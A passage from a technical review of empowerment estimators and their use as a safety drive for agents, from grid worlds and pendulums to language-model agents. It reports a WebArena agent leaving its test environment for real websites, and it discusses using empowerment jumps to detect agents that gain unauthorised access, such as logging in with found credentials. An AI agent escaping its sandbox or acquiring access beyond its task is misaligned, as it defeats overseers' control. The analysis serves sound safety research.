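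Jung and colleagues also had to add artificial noise. In a continuous world without noise, two action sequences almost never end in exactly the same place, so nearly every state gets the maximum score of log N^K. A robot wedged between two shelves with a millimetre of play would score as high as one in an empty hall. The amount of noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. With too little noise, all states still score near the maximum, and with too much, the choice of action seems to make no difference. They chose the amount by trial and error for each task.

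Daubt and Redder argue that the choice does not affect which state has the highest empowerment, since noise that is equal everywhere lowers all values by the same constant. That holds for slight noise when the agent's actions vary continuously, but not when the agent has a finite list of actions, because slight noise then leaves almost every state at the same maximum.

Sampling also adds errors, and one of them made a simulated bicycle fall over. The bicycle started upright but was already tipping at 20 degrees per second. The empowerment controller of Jung and colleagues kept it from falling when it tipped to one side but not the other, although the two situations are mirror images. With more samples, the controller prevented the fall in both cases. Jung and colleagues note that these starts were close to the point where no controller could have prevented a fall. Few actions still work near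 that point, so a small error can make the controller choose a wrong one.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the program must first learn them. Jung and colleagues use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. They train one for every combination of action and state variable, or ten for the pendulum. To predict several steps ahead, the program uses its average prediction for each step as the starting point for the next and ignores the accumulated uncertainty. This makes the predictions look more precise than they are, which tends to raise the empowerment estimate.

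The program also raises the score of any action whose result it cannot predict well, and the score approaches log N^K, the highest possible value, as uncertainty grows. This makes the agent explore, and it learned to balance the pendulum within 3 episodes of 500 steps. R-MAX, an algorithm that explores exhaustively and also had to learn the task's costs, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states. Exploring this way can do no permanent harm to a simulated pendulum, but a robot that followed the same rule at the top of an unfamiliar staircase would rate the staircase as highly as any place in the building until it had tried it.

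### A lower bound that a network can learn

Mohamed and Rezende needed neither a model of the world nor a list of all action sequences. They start from the same mutual information with the roles of actions and results exchanged:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about which action sequence the agent will use. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the end state. If the sequence can always be identified from the end state, the second term is zero.

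The second term is the difficult one, because it depends on p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent used sequence a if it went from s to s′. Working this out requires all the transition probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a neural network's guess, q(a | s′, s). A wrong guess can only increase the observer's average surprise, −log q. The increase equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is never negative. Therefore

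I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

where E is the average over the sequences the agent tries and the end states that follow. The two sides are equal when the guesses are perfect, and the gap between them is the average divergence. The right-hand side needs no transition probabilities, because the program can try a sequence, see where it leads, and check how much probability the network gave to the sequence it used.

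The source network, ω(a | s), generates action sequences, and the decoder network, q, uses the start and end states to predict which sequence the agent followed. For example, if an agent starts in the middle of a room and ends at the north wall, a good decoder assigns higher probability to sequences with many steps north.

Training alternates between the two. The decoder learns from recorded triples of start state, sequence and end state, as in ordinary supervised learning. The source then shifts towards sequences that the decoder can recognize from their results:

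ω(a | s) = exp(β E[log q(a | s′, s)]) / Z(s)

Here β controls how strongly the source favours recognizable sequences, and Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this ideal source, the empowerment estimate is log Z(s) / β. Computing Z(s) exactly would again mean going through all sequences, so another network learns to predict it. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the horizon. But the prediction can be too high, so the estimate the agent uses is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

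Mohamed and Rezende compared their empowerment estimates with exact Blahut–Arimoto values in three worlds of at most 400 states each: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of connected rooms. The agent had five actions and a five-step horizon, and the network's only input was images of 20 by 20 pixels. In all three, the estimates followed the same pattern across the world as the exact values, and were highest at the centre of the room, at the centre of the cross, and near the doors of the connected rooms.

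For the connected rooms, the reported correlation between estimated and exact values is 1.00, and the R² is 0.90. A correlation that high means the points lie almost on a straight line, but the lower R² probably means that the estimates along that line differ from the exact values. The estimates would then rank the states correctly but be somewhat off in size. An agent that just moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment needs only the ranking, but the size also matters if a designer adds empowerment to a task reward.

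This is good evidence for the method in rooms with fixed walls, but the agent can undo every move there, so the check did not cover any traps or irreversible transitions. Mohamed and Rezende then tested the method in worlds with flowing lava and a predator, where they had no exact values for comparison.

### The Gaussian-channel estimator

Zhao and colleagues considered variational lower bounds biased, unstable in training and wasteful of data. Their alternative assumes a particular kind of channel whose capacity has a known formula. In this channel, the later observation is a linear function of the actions plus random noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

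O = G(s) × A + noise

The matrix G(s) describes how strongly each action affects each part of the observation when the agent starts in state s. For a robot that is free to move, pushing forward changes its position a lot, so the matrix has large entries. If the robot is wedged, all the entries are close to zero. Salge and colleagues used the same channel in earlier work, but with a known matrix. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to predict the matrix from experience.

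Few real systems are linear, so additional networks translate observations and action sequences into an internal code. Training minimizes two errors at once. The first is the error in reconstructing the original observations and actions from the code, and the second is the error in predicting the later observation, within the code, by multiplying the actions by the matrix.

To compute the capacity, the program splits the matrix into independent directions by a standard operation called singular value decomposition. Each direction has a gain σᵢ, which is how much the result changes for a given change in the action. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the agent has a limited total power P to divide among the directions, then

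E(s) = max ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ), where the powers pᵢ add up to P

The best division of power is pᵢ = max(w − 1/σᵢ², 0), with w chosen so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a container with an uneven floor. The strongest directions are the deepest and fill first, and the weakest may get no power. With gains of 2 and 0.5 and a total power of 1, all the power goes to the first direction and the capacity is 1.16 bits. With a total power of 10, the first direction gets 6.875, the second gets 3.125, and the capacity is 2.83 bits.

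Zhao and colleagues print the capacity formula without the squares on the gains. The squares belong there because doubling a gain doubles the size of the signal and so quadruples its variance. The general formula for the same channel in the paper by Chung and colleagues confirms this. Code that copies the printed formula can rank states in the wrong order. With a total power of 1, a state with two gains of 6 has a higher capacity than a state with a single gain of 17, but the formula without squares gives it a lower one. Zhao and colleagues also print the variational bound with its inequality sign reversed. The term they drop from the mutual information is never negative, so the remainder can only be a lower bound.

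The main test of the method was whether an agent rewarded only for empowerment would learn to keep a simulated system stable. The experiments included both the method of Mohamed and Rezende and a later variational method by Karl and colleagues.

| Test | Gaussian-channel estimator | Earlier estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a box | Keeps the ball near the centre | Both succeed |
| Pendulum | Consistently balances it upright | Neither does so consistently |
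| Pendulum seen only in images | Swings it up and balances it | Mohamed and Rezende's gives the upright position no high value |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Keeps it standing | Not compared; random actions make it fall |

Zhao and colleagues also compared the empowerment landscapes, this time including two methods for learning skills. All five methods produced the right landscape for the ball. For the pendulum, only their own method and that of Karl and colleagues came close to the reference. Zhao and colleagues' estimates also varied less across ten training runs than those of the other methods and settled sooner.

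The pendulum comparison is not fully independent, because the reference landscape relies on the same approximation as Zhao and colleagues' estimator. They call this landscape the ground truth, but they calculated it by treating the pendulum as a linear Gaussian channel over three short time steps. The variational methods do not make this approximation. The estimators also produce numbers on different scales, so Zhao and colleagues had to normalize the landscapes before comparing them. The tests therefore assess the shape of the landscape and the resulting behaviour, but do not measure the estimates' error in bits.

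Results on the hopper depend heavily on the details of the method. Zhao and colleagues used a 64-step horizon and trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Chung and colleagues dropped a hopper from a height and tried to right it with a standard empowerment controller, which also used a linear Gaussian channel but chose actions from the slope of the empowerment landscape. Its estimates swung wildly and then fell to a low value, and the hopper never stabilized. Their own controller, which measures empowerment around a planned sequence of actions, got the hopper up and into a steady crouch. They were surprised that the crouch had higher estimated empowerment than standing upright.

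They also report that their method is very sensitive to the horizon, that a longer horizon does not always improve the result, and that the method needs many simulated trials. They suggest that more complex systems will require estimators without the linear Gaussian assumption, but researchers still use that assumption where it fits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies water-filling to groups of agents, with an extra matrix that selects which parts of the future state each agent tries to control.

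For safety, the main problem with a linear channel is that it assumes twice the push gives twice the movement. Chung and colleagues note that this is reasonable only for small actions. The assumption fails abruptly at a wall, a cliff edge or a door that locks behind the agent. If a robot stands a hand's width from a stairwell, the program can learn from small movements how the robot moves on the floor, but not that it could fall. The internal code in Zhao and colleagues' method could in principle represent the edge as well, but only if the training data includes robots that went over it.

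### Skills and what they leave out

Many recent systems replace fixed action sequences with skills, which are complete policies like the options that Gregor and colleagues used for closed-loop empowerment. A discriminator network takes the starting state and a later state and predicts which skill the agent was using. The variational bound is the same, with a skill in place of an action sequence.

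Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, analyse what such a discriminator learns. They assume that it guesses as well as possible, which makes the bound exact. They acknowledge that the definition of empowerment requires maximizing over the probabilities of the skills, while practical methods fix those probabilities in advance and train only the skills.

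Their main result is that the discriminator needs two different descriptions of each state: a forward description of what the agent can do from there, and a backward description of how the agent could have got there. Suppose a door is locked half the time, at random. The spot in front of the door has the same backward description whether the door is locked or open, because the same actions lead there. Its forward description differs, because the agent can go through the door only when it is open.

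Earlier methods generally use a single description for both purposes, and Bastankhah and colleagues show that this can make the estimate badly wrong. They built a small world in which an agent can choose between two states that offer the same future, which gives it 0.69 nats (1 bit) of empowerment. When they forced the discriminator to describe the two states identically, as a shared description would, it could no longer identify which one the agent had chosen, and the estimate fell to zero, the same value a trap would get.

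Skill-based estimators seem good at ignoring distractions such as flickering lights and passing traffic. In three simulated environments, Bastankhah and colleagues added random signals that the agent could not influence. The learned descriptions responded at least 1,000 times more strongly to the relevant parts of the state than to the added noise. The researchers also show that the two descriptions together can miss features that do affect the agent's control. They prove that the backward description captures all such features if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and, for any two of its states, there is some state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the given number of steps. Outside those conditions, an estimator could in principle miss a feature that makes a place dangerous.

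Results from different estimators are also hard to compare because the estimators often measure different quantities. The original definition uses the state after exactly n steps. Bastankhah and colleagues use the state at a random later time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses directed information over the whole trajectory. Two correct estimators can therefore give the same state different values and even rank two states differently, as they do at the one-way door.

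### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as clicking a link, typing a password or calling a software tool. Its observations are text, and the same situation can be worded in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes EELMA, an empowerment estimator for such agents.

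EELMA measures effective empowerment, not capacity, which is a state's true empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that effective empowerment can never exceed capacity. When Song and colleagues made two games harder by adding movable boxes or extra disks, effective empowerment fell further below the exact capacity, computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, because the agents failed to use some of their options.

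The estimator first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different wordings of the same fact end up close together. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits, one given the present observation and action, and the other given the present observation alone. The networks learn both scores by picking out the true later observation from among others taken from different records. The estimate is the average difference between the scores, which measures how much the action helps predict the later observation beyond what the present observation already provides. Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

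Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they varied the wording of the observations, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits in the grid world and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for estimates made by counting identical texts. But the agents' average effective empowerment in the puzzle was only around 0.3 bits, so an error of 0.13 bits is still large.

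On realistic tasks, the estimates sometimes measured the wrong kind of influence. Song and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of copied websites for testing web agents. The estimates tracked success closely on three of the four kinds of site and not at all on the fourth, an online shop. Qwen2.5 had a high empowerment estimate on the copy of Reddit although it did badly at the tasks there. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many more states. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented various invalid commands and got various error messages back. EELMA counted this as influence too, and so ranked the weakest model highest.

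Song and colleagues call the Reddit estimate inflated because the extra websites were irrelevant to the task. But an agent that leaves its test environment does gain influence, so the estimate may have been accurate in that respect. That gain is a reason not to use the measure as a reward, since training would then encourage agents to leave.

The measure may be more useful as a warning. Song and colleagues propose using jumps in it to detect agents that gain access to more than they should. In another experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09 bits, although the estimator had no information that logging in was important. The negative value is an error, since the true quantity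 cannot fall below zero. It suggests that individual readings can be wrong by a tenth of a bit or more, about a third of the average score for valid details.

### How errors can lead an agent into a trap

A lower bound on empowerment can lead an agent into a trap if it underrates the better states. It can't overrate a trap with zero empowerment, because a valid lower bound never exceeds the true value. But suppose an agent can enter either a yard, where 16 action sequences lead to 16 different places, or a closet, where it can turn a dial to any of 8 settings. The true values are 4 bits for the yard and 3 for the closet. The decoder can identify every dial setting, but the yard looks much the same everywhere, so there it can only narrow each result down to four equally likely sequences. That uncertainty reduces the yard's bound by 2 bits, to 4 − 2 = 2. The agent therefore prefers the closet,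 and is trapped if the door locks behind it.

This kind of mistake is probably systematic, because small, simple places with a few distinct results are easier to decode than large, varied ones, and traps are often small and simple. More training helps only if the network can learn the difference.

Random errors cause a different problem, because an agent that always picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. If five neighbouring states each have 3 bits of empowerment and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the highest of the five estimates will be about 3.6 bits on average. The difference in empowerment between an open floor and a pit is large enough to be detected despite such errors, but many irreversible moves produce a much smaller difference. With a 15-step horizon, going through the one-way door reduces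 an agent's empowerment by only 0.06 bits, which is about the size of EELMA's typical error in the grid world. An agent with errors that large could easily go through the door, even though it would stay back if it calculated empowerment exactly.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a high value for mutual information from a modest number of samples unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. If a method's lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with N samples the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples, this limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Empowerment in a grid world is far below that, but an agent that controls many objects over a long horizon might reach it. The guaranteed values for a huge enclosed region and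 for the even larger world outside could then both be stuck at the limit, which would hide the empowerment the agent loses by entering the region. McAllester and Stratos note that estimators without a guarantee can still work well in practice.

The proof relies on the fact that samples miss rare events, which matters even more for traps. If an event has a probability of 1/N, then N samples will miss it at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large. Suppose one in every 10,000 of a robot's movements would make it fall down a stairwell. After 10,000 movements, there is a 37% chance that the robot has never fallen and that its training data contains no example of a fall.

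A model trained on that data can only extrapolate beyond the edge. It will probably predict level floor in all directions, and so compute a high empowerment for a spot in mid-air. None of the estimators can correct this by themselves, since the decoder, the matrix and the discriminator all learn from the same experience. Early training is risky for the same reason. In the pendulum experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the empowerment estimates took about 200,000 steps to settle, and until then the agent was acting on inaccurate ones.

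A designer could reverse Jung and colleagues' rule and give uncertain states a low score instead of a high one. The robot would then stay on familiar ground, but it would learn more slowly and might never find a useful room. The reversed rule would work only if the model's uncertainty rose near the edge of a stairwell, and the multi-step predictions of Jung and colleagues' model tend to understate uncertainty. Otherwise the robot has to learn about stairwells from a simulator that contains them or from a person who knows where they are, and needing either one removes part of the advantage of not having to list the dangers.

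## Simulations in which empowerment is the only goal

A robot could be damaged while learning about hazards such as stairwells. The best-known empowerment simulations avoid this problem by giving the agent the rules of its world or letting it practise where mistakes do no lasting damage. The agents have no task reward, so anything they do to stay alive comes from empowerment alone.

Most of the classic examples come from three studies in the early to mid-2010s. In all three, the agent looks one action ahead and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest estimated empowerment.

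| Study | World | Horizon | Effect of harm | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and colleagues | Blocks divided by a lava stream | 15 | Moves stop working | Built a bridge and crossed |
| Salge and colleagues | Blocks with spreading lava | 15 | Moves stop working | Built an island, a cave or a dam |
| Mohamed and Rezende | Maze and corridor with flowing lava | 5 | Agent starts again | Walled off the lava with bricks |
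| Mohamed and Rezende | Open surface with a predator | 5 | Agent moves to a random place | Fled |
| Jung and colleagues | Pendulum | 3 | No harm possible | Swung up and balanced |
| Jung and colleagues | Bicycle | 3 | Actions stop working after a fall | Stayed up from most recoverable starts |
| Jung and colleagues | Two-part gymnast on a bar | 5 | No harm possible | Swung up into a handstand |

### Lava in a world of blocks

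The agent in the block world of Salge and colleagues has twelve actions. It can walk in four directions, climbing one block if necessary, and it can pick up or place a block on any of its six sides. It can also destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. To estimate empowerment, the program runs an exact copy of the world through 1,000 random 15-step action sequences and counts the different places where the agent ends up. Because the program counts only the agent's locations, carrying a block raises the estimate only if it helps the agent reach more places.

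In one simulation without lava, Salge and colleagues placed an agent on top of a pile of earth. The agent could dig but not climb, and over 1,000 turns it usually stayed where it was. The argument about reachable sets predicts this behaviour, because digging down would have irreversibly reduced the number of places the agent could reach. Its empowerment still included the places below, which it could have visited only by giving up the surface. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

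In the lava worlds, an agent that touches lava dies. Its move commands then have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. When a stream of lava cut the world in two, the agent started on the smaller side. It typically crossed within 50 turns by picking up a block of earth from one cell back and placing it over the stream.

The other lava world has no safe side. Lava starts in one corner and spreads every five turns. The agent ignores it at first, because lava can advance only about three cells within a 15-step horizon. From about turn 10, the number of reachable places falls and the agent begins to react. Most often it places a block and steps onto it, ending up on a small island in the lava. Other agents dig a cave and keep its roof intact, or stop the flow with a dam and a trench.

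No agent died in about 50 runs. This is encouraging, but if the true death rate were 6%, about one in twenty sets of 50 runs would still have no deaths. Some agents ended up on an island one block wide and did nothing there, which is close to being trapped.

Salge and colleagues concede that a reinforcement-learning agent with a large penalty for touching lava would avoid it too, though they did not run one for comparison. They favor empowerment because the same drive also produced bridges and caves, which a designer would otherwise have to reward separately.

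### Why the agent builds a bridge

An agent that looks one action ahead does not plan to cross the lava, so it builds a bridge only if each action needed to build it raises its empowerment, including actions that seem useless by themselves, such as picking up a block.

A simplified version has an eight-step horizon. The near bank is a strip of three cells, and the agent stands in the middle one with a loose block in reach. The lava is one cell wide and harmless unless the agent steps into it. A long corridor lies beyond it. To cross, the agent has to pick up the block, step to the edge, lay the block on the lava and walk over it. The table shows how many cells the agent could end up in at each stage.

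| Situation | Possible end cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the loose block | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| Holding the block | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| At the edge with the block | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Block laid on the lava | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Standing on the bridge | 12 | 3.58 bits |

At the start, the agent would need four of its eight steps to get onto the bridge, leaving four for the corridor. Once it holds the block, it has five steps left for the corridor, so it can get one cell further. Each completed act frees another step.

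This works only if the horizon is long enough. With a two-step horizon, the agent could end up in the same three cells with or without the block, so it would have no reason to pick the block up. An agent with an eight-step horizon would not fetch a block from twenty steps away either, because it could not get the block and cross within eight steps.

Random sampling probably made the increases steeper in the block world. There are more than 15 quadrillion possible 15-step sequences, and few of the 1,000 the program tries will pick up a block, carry it to the lava and put it in the right place. Once the agent has the block, more of the samples reach the far side. Salge and colleagues point out that sampling is more likely to find places the agent can reach in many ways, and that the random errors sometimes help the agent leave a spot where every possible next step looks worse.

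The same logic can make an agent shut itself in. Mohamed and Rezende gave their agent images of a maze that gradually fills with lava. The agent built a wall at the entrance to one of the corridors, which was the only way to protect itself. In a second test, it walled off the lava in a single corridor. A brick normally lowers empowerment because it blocks a path, but it raises empowerment when the lava is so close that most five-step action sequences would otherwise end in it. By building the wall, the agent gives up cells it was about to lose anyway and keeps the few on its own side. Mohamed and Rezende show individual runs and do not report how often the agent survived.

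### When harm sends the agent somewhere else

In Mohamed and Rezende's predator test, the agent and the predator are balls rolling on a surface, and the agent moves by applying a force in any direction. When the predator catches it, the agent reappears at a random place. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

A reset had the opposite effect in the taxi world of Jung and colleagues, where delivering the passenger returns the taxi to the centre. Three-step empowerment ranged from about 5 to 16 effective end states. It rose both within two steps of a waiting passenger and near the destination, but the reset made the relative gain larger at the destination. Jung and colleagues mapped these values without running an agent, but an agent that followed the map would head for the reset.

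Being near a predator lowers empowerment because capture becomes hard to avoid and wipes out the effects of the agent's other actions. The random landing place after capture is not enough to explain the difference. An agent with eight actions that lead to eight different cells has 3 bits of empowerment. If it gains a ninth action, letting the predator catch it, and capture always sends it to the same new cell, its empowerment rises to 3.17 bits. If capture instead sends it to a random cell out of 100, including the original eight, empowerment still rises, to 3.11 bits, because an agent that turns up far away has almost certainly chosen to be caught. Empowerment falls to zero only if the predator catches the agent whatever it does.

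Whether an agent avoids a hazard also depends on what happens afterwards. An agent that looks one action ahead refuses to step into lava that disables it for good, because the next state has zero empowerment. If the hazard instead resets the agent to a random place, the next state has ordinary empowerment. An agent cornered by the predator should then let itself be caught, since a random place probably offers more options than the corner. Mohamed and Rezende do not report such a case, but nothing in the objective rules it out.

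So these agents avoid a harm only if the designer has represented it as a loss of control. A designer can model death as a state where the agent's actions no longer work or as a restart in the middle of the map, and the two versions can produce opposite behaviour. Resets are routine in reinforcement learning, so a designer could easily make the mistake of treating death as a reset without noticing.

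### Pendulums, a gymnast and a bicycle

In Jung and colleagues' simulation, a pendulum hangs from a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so the controller must first swing it back and forth. With three-step empowerment as its only goal, the controller swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. Its movements were nearly the same as those of a controller optimized to reach the upright position as fast as possible.

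This result was important for control, but it tells us little about safety. Falling does not harm the pendulum, which can always swing up again. Empowerment is high at the top because the pendulum is unstable there, so a small push has a large effect on where it goes next. Falling did not harm the gymnast either, a two-part robot that can push only at the hips. Jung and colleagues also helped it by providing a ready-made "balance" action, designed by standard engineering methods, that works only close to the handstand.

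The bicycle is a better test because a fall is permanent. Once the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, no action has any effect. Jung and colleagues tried 143 combinations of starting angle and tipping speed and counted a run as a success if the bicycle was still going after 20 seconds. The controller succeeded from a wide range of starting conditions, and in many of the failures no controller could have prevented the fall.

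Jung and colleagues explain why these tasks suit empowerment. All are what they call survival-type problems, in which the system has to stay in a stable region. The physics is also smooth, so even with a short horizon, small local differences in empowerment point towards the safest region. They leave open which other systems have this property. When a door locks behind the agent, there is no such gradual change to warn it beforehand. They also chose each horizon informally, as the shortest one that produced the desired behaviour, so the successes do not show that a designer could pick the right horizon in advance.

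### Comparison with maximum occupancy and other drives

More recent studies compare empowerment with other drives that need no task. The main rival is the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed as a theory of animal behaviour. It rewards an agent for following paths that are as varied as possible. The reward at each step is

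α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, a)

The first term measures how unpredictably the agent chooses its actions, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the balance between them, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. A dead agent has only one action with one result, so it gets no further reward. This gives the agent a reason to stay alive, as empowerment does. But empowerment subtracts uncertainty about results, while maximum occupancy adds it whenever β is above zero.

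Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, suggests that these agents seem purposeful because they count future as well as present variety. An agent that counted only present variety would act as randomly as possible.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowerment with maximum occupancy in two small simulated worlds. In a grid world where the agent had to eat, the agent with five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In the other world, a cart had to keep a pole within 36 degrees of vertical without hitting the ends of its track. The agent with three-step empowerment kept the pole close to upright, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

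Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider the empowerment agent's behaviour too repetitive. That is a fair criticism of a theory of animals, but the designer of a safety system would want repetitive behaviour far from the limits. When the team made the results of actions uncertain on half of the track, maximum occupancy agents with β above zero spent more time there, which significantly shortened their lives in some settings.

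The pole experiment also tested a much simpler agent, which received 1 point for every step it stayed alive. It too kept the pole near upright, on paths similar to those of the empowerment agent. This is a problem for the safety proposal because both agents depend on a simulator in which someone has already defined death, and once death is defined, a survival reward is far easier to compute than empowerment.

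It is harder to say which drive keeps agents alive longest, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues were studying how varied the agents' behaviour was. They added random actions to the survival-reward agents until those agents lived as long, on average, as the maximum occupancy agents. Their comparison with empowerment was also about variety.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, from September 2026, looks more closely at survival. The agent lives in a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 from a meal, can store up to 30, and dies at zero. Each source is sometimes empty, and the agent can find out only by going there. The paper compares maximum occupancy and five-step empowerment with active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce uncertainty about their surroundings.

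The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two sources. The empowerment agent went to one and explored only a little around it, as did the more cautious active inference agents. Active inference has a setting that controls how random the agent's choices are. The most random version lived for an average of 539 steps, and the least random, which hardly ever left its source, for 4,883. The maximum occupancy agent lived about as long as one of the more random versions.

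In this world, staying close to food clearly beat roaming. Empowerment produced behaviour much like that of cautious active inference, which is a good sign for survival, but agents that occupy similar positions on a map do not necessarily live equally long. The world also suits a five-step horizon, because no cell is more than four moves from food. If the nearest food were eight moves away, an agent with a five-step horizon would not detect the danger of starving until it was too late to get there. The researchers did not try a ten-step horizon because it would have required too much computation.

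The active inference agents' behavior also depends heavily on how death is represented. Their designers have to assign a penalty to it. With that penalty set to zero, all but the more decisive versions rated being nearly dead above being well fed, and so had an incentive to starve.

The agents in these two studies stay in one place because of how empowerment itself works. Salge and colleagues explain that the measure was never meant to make agents explore. An agent has no reason to move if it has plenty of control where it is, even if it knows little about its world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adds that every information-based reward has this problem, and that the solution probably has to come from the environment. Staying put is acceptable if the place is safe, but the agent has no separate way of checking whether it is.

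### A larger world

Recent work has mostly aimed for more complex behaviour and larger worlds. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* studies two agents joined by a tendon and a flock that can be steered, and finds characteristic forms of group organization in both. The most ambitious test so far that is relevant to survival is *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), which trained agents in a fast version of Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights monsters.

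The method trains two policies together. One learns as many distinguishable skills as it can from each starting state, and the number of skills is used to estimate that state's empowerment. The other learns to reach states where the estimate is high. After a billion steps, the agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward.

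Ji and colleagues also tested Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method in simpler worlds with a four-legged robot or a robot gripper. Their own agent walked to the middle of an arena, where it had the most room, but the agent using the older method barely moved. The early lava and predator results are therefore weak evidence of how that method would behave in a larger world.

In Crafter, the agents dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Each example that Ji and colleagues highlight comes from a single training run, so the examples show that such behaviour can emerge but not how reliably it protects the agent. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned survival skills, but not the more complex crafting, so the advantage of empowerment in this comparison was a wider range of behaviour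 rather than longer survival.

Ji and colleagues chose to measure the agent's empowerment only by its control over its inventory, leaving out health, hunger and thirst. If they had included health, the agent would have gained empowerment from being able to set its health precisely, even with a skill that reliably lowered it.

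## Experiments that add empowerment to a task reward

An agent that seeks only empowerment has no reason to do a task, so several researchers have combined empowerment with a task reward in simulation. In the most encouraging experiment, a drone succeeded on 99% of maps instead of 82%. In others, agents that put too much weight on keeping options open stopped before reaching the goal. Most studies measured how fast an agent learned or which route it took, and in several, nothing could harm the agent.

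The simplest way to combine empowerment with a task reward is to give the agent the task reward plus β × E(s), where E(s) is the empowerment of its current state and β is a weight the designer chooses. A designer can also multiply the task reward by empowerment, or build both into the Bellman equation, which reinforcement-learning algorithms use to calculate the long-term value of a state. In a fourth approach, the agent must meet a minimum standard on the task and keeps as many options open as that standard allows.

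### The double tunnel

Zhao and colleagues tested an added empowerment bonus in a square box, 20 units on a side, with a thick wall across the middle. Two tunnels lead through the wall. The middle one is narrow and close to the goal, while the one on the right is wider but farther away. The agent is a ball of radius 1 that can move up to half a unit per step in each dimension. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus β times its five-step empowerment at every step. The researchers computed empowerment with their Gaussian-channel estimator.

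The tunnels are 10 units long, so an agent halfway through one cannot get out within five steps, and the walls of the narrow tunnel also block most sideways movement. As expected, estimated empowerment was lower in the narrow tunnel. As β increased, the trained agents preferred the wide tunnel more strongly, even though they took longer to reach the goal that way.

Zhao and colleagues call the wide route safer, but hitting a wall does no harm. The simulator moves the ball back to the nearest free spot, and the ball loses a little time. No accident is possible in either tunnel, so the experiment doesn't test whether empowerment prevents accidents. It shows that empowerment leads the agent to prefer open space, which is not always safer, since a pedestrian has more room to move on a motorway than on the footpath beside it.

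### When loitering beats finishing

An added bonus can also give an agent a reason not to finish. In the double tunnel, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the bonus ends with it. Each step counts for 0.95 of the one before. If the bonus is b per step everywhere, an agent that never finishes collects

b × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = b / (1 − 0.95) = 20b

An agent next to the goal can collect a reward of 1 immediately, so loitering is worth more whenever the empowerment bonus b is above 0.05. With an empowerment of 5 bits, any β above 0.01 is too large.

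The distance to the goal does not change this threshold. An agent k steps away collects the same bonuses during those k steps whether it approaches the goal or not, and then chooses between 1 and 20b. The limit of 200 steps per episode hardly matters either, because at this discount the bonuses after step 200 would add less than 0.01% to the total. An agent that could observe how many steps remained would collect bonuses until it had just enough steps left to reach the goal, and then go there.

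The threshold is lower if the way to the goal leads through a confined place. Suppose the bonus is 0.04 per step in the open and 0.03 in a tunnel that takes 20 steps to cross, with the goal at the far end. Staying at the entrance forever is worth 0.80, while going through is worth 0.74. So β has to be large enough to affect the agent's choice of route but small enough for the agent to finish, and the range of values that meet both conditions can be narrow.

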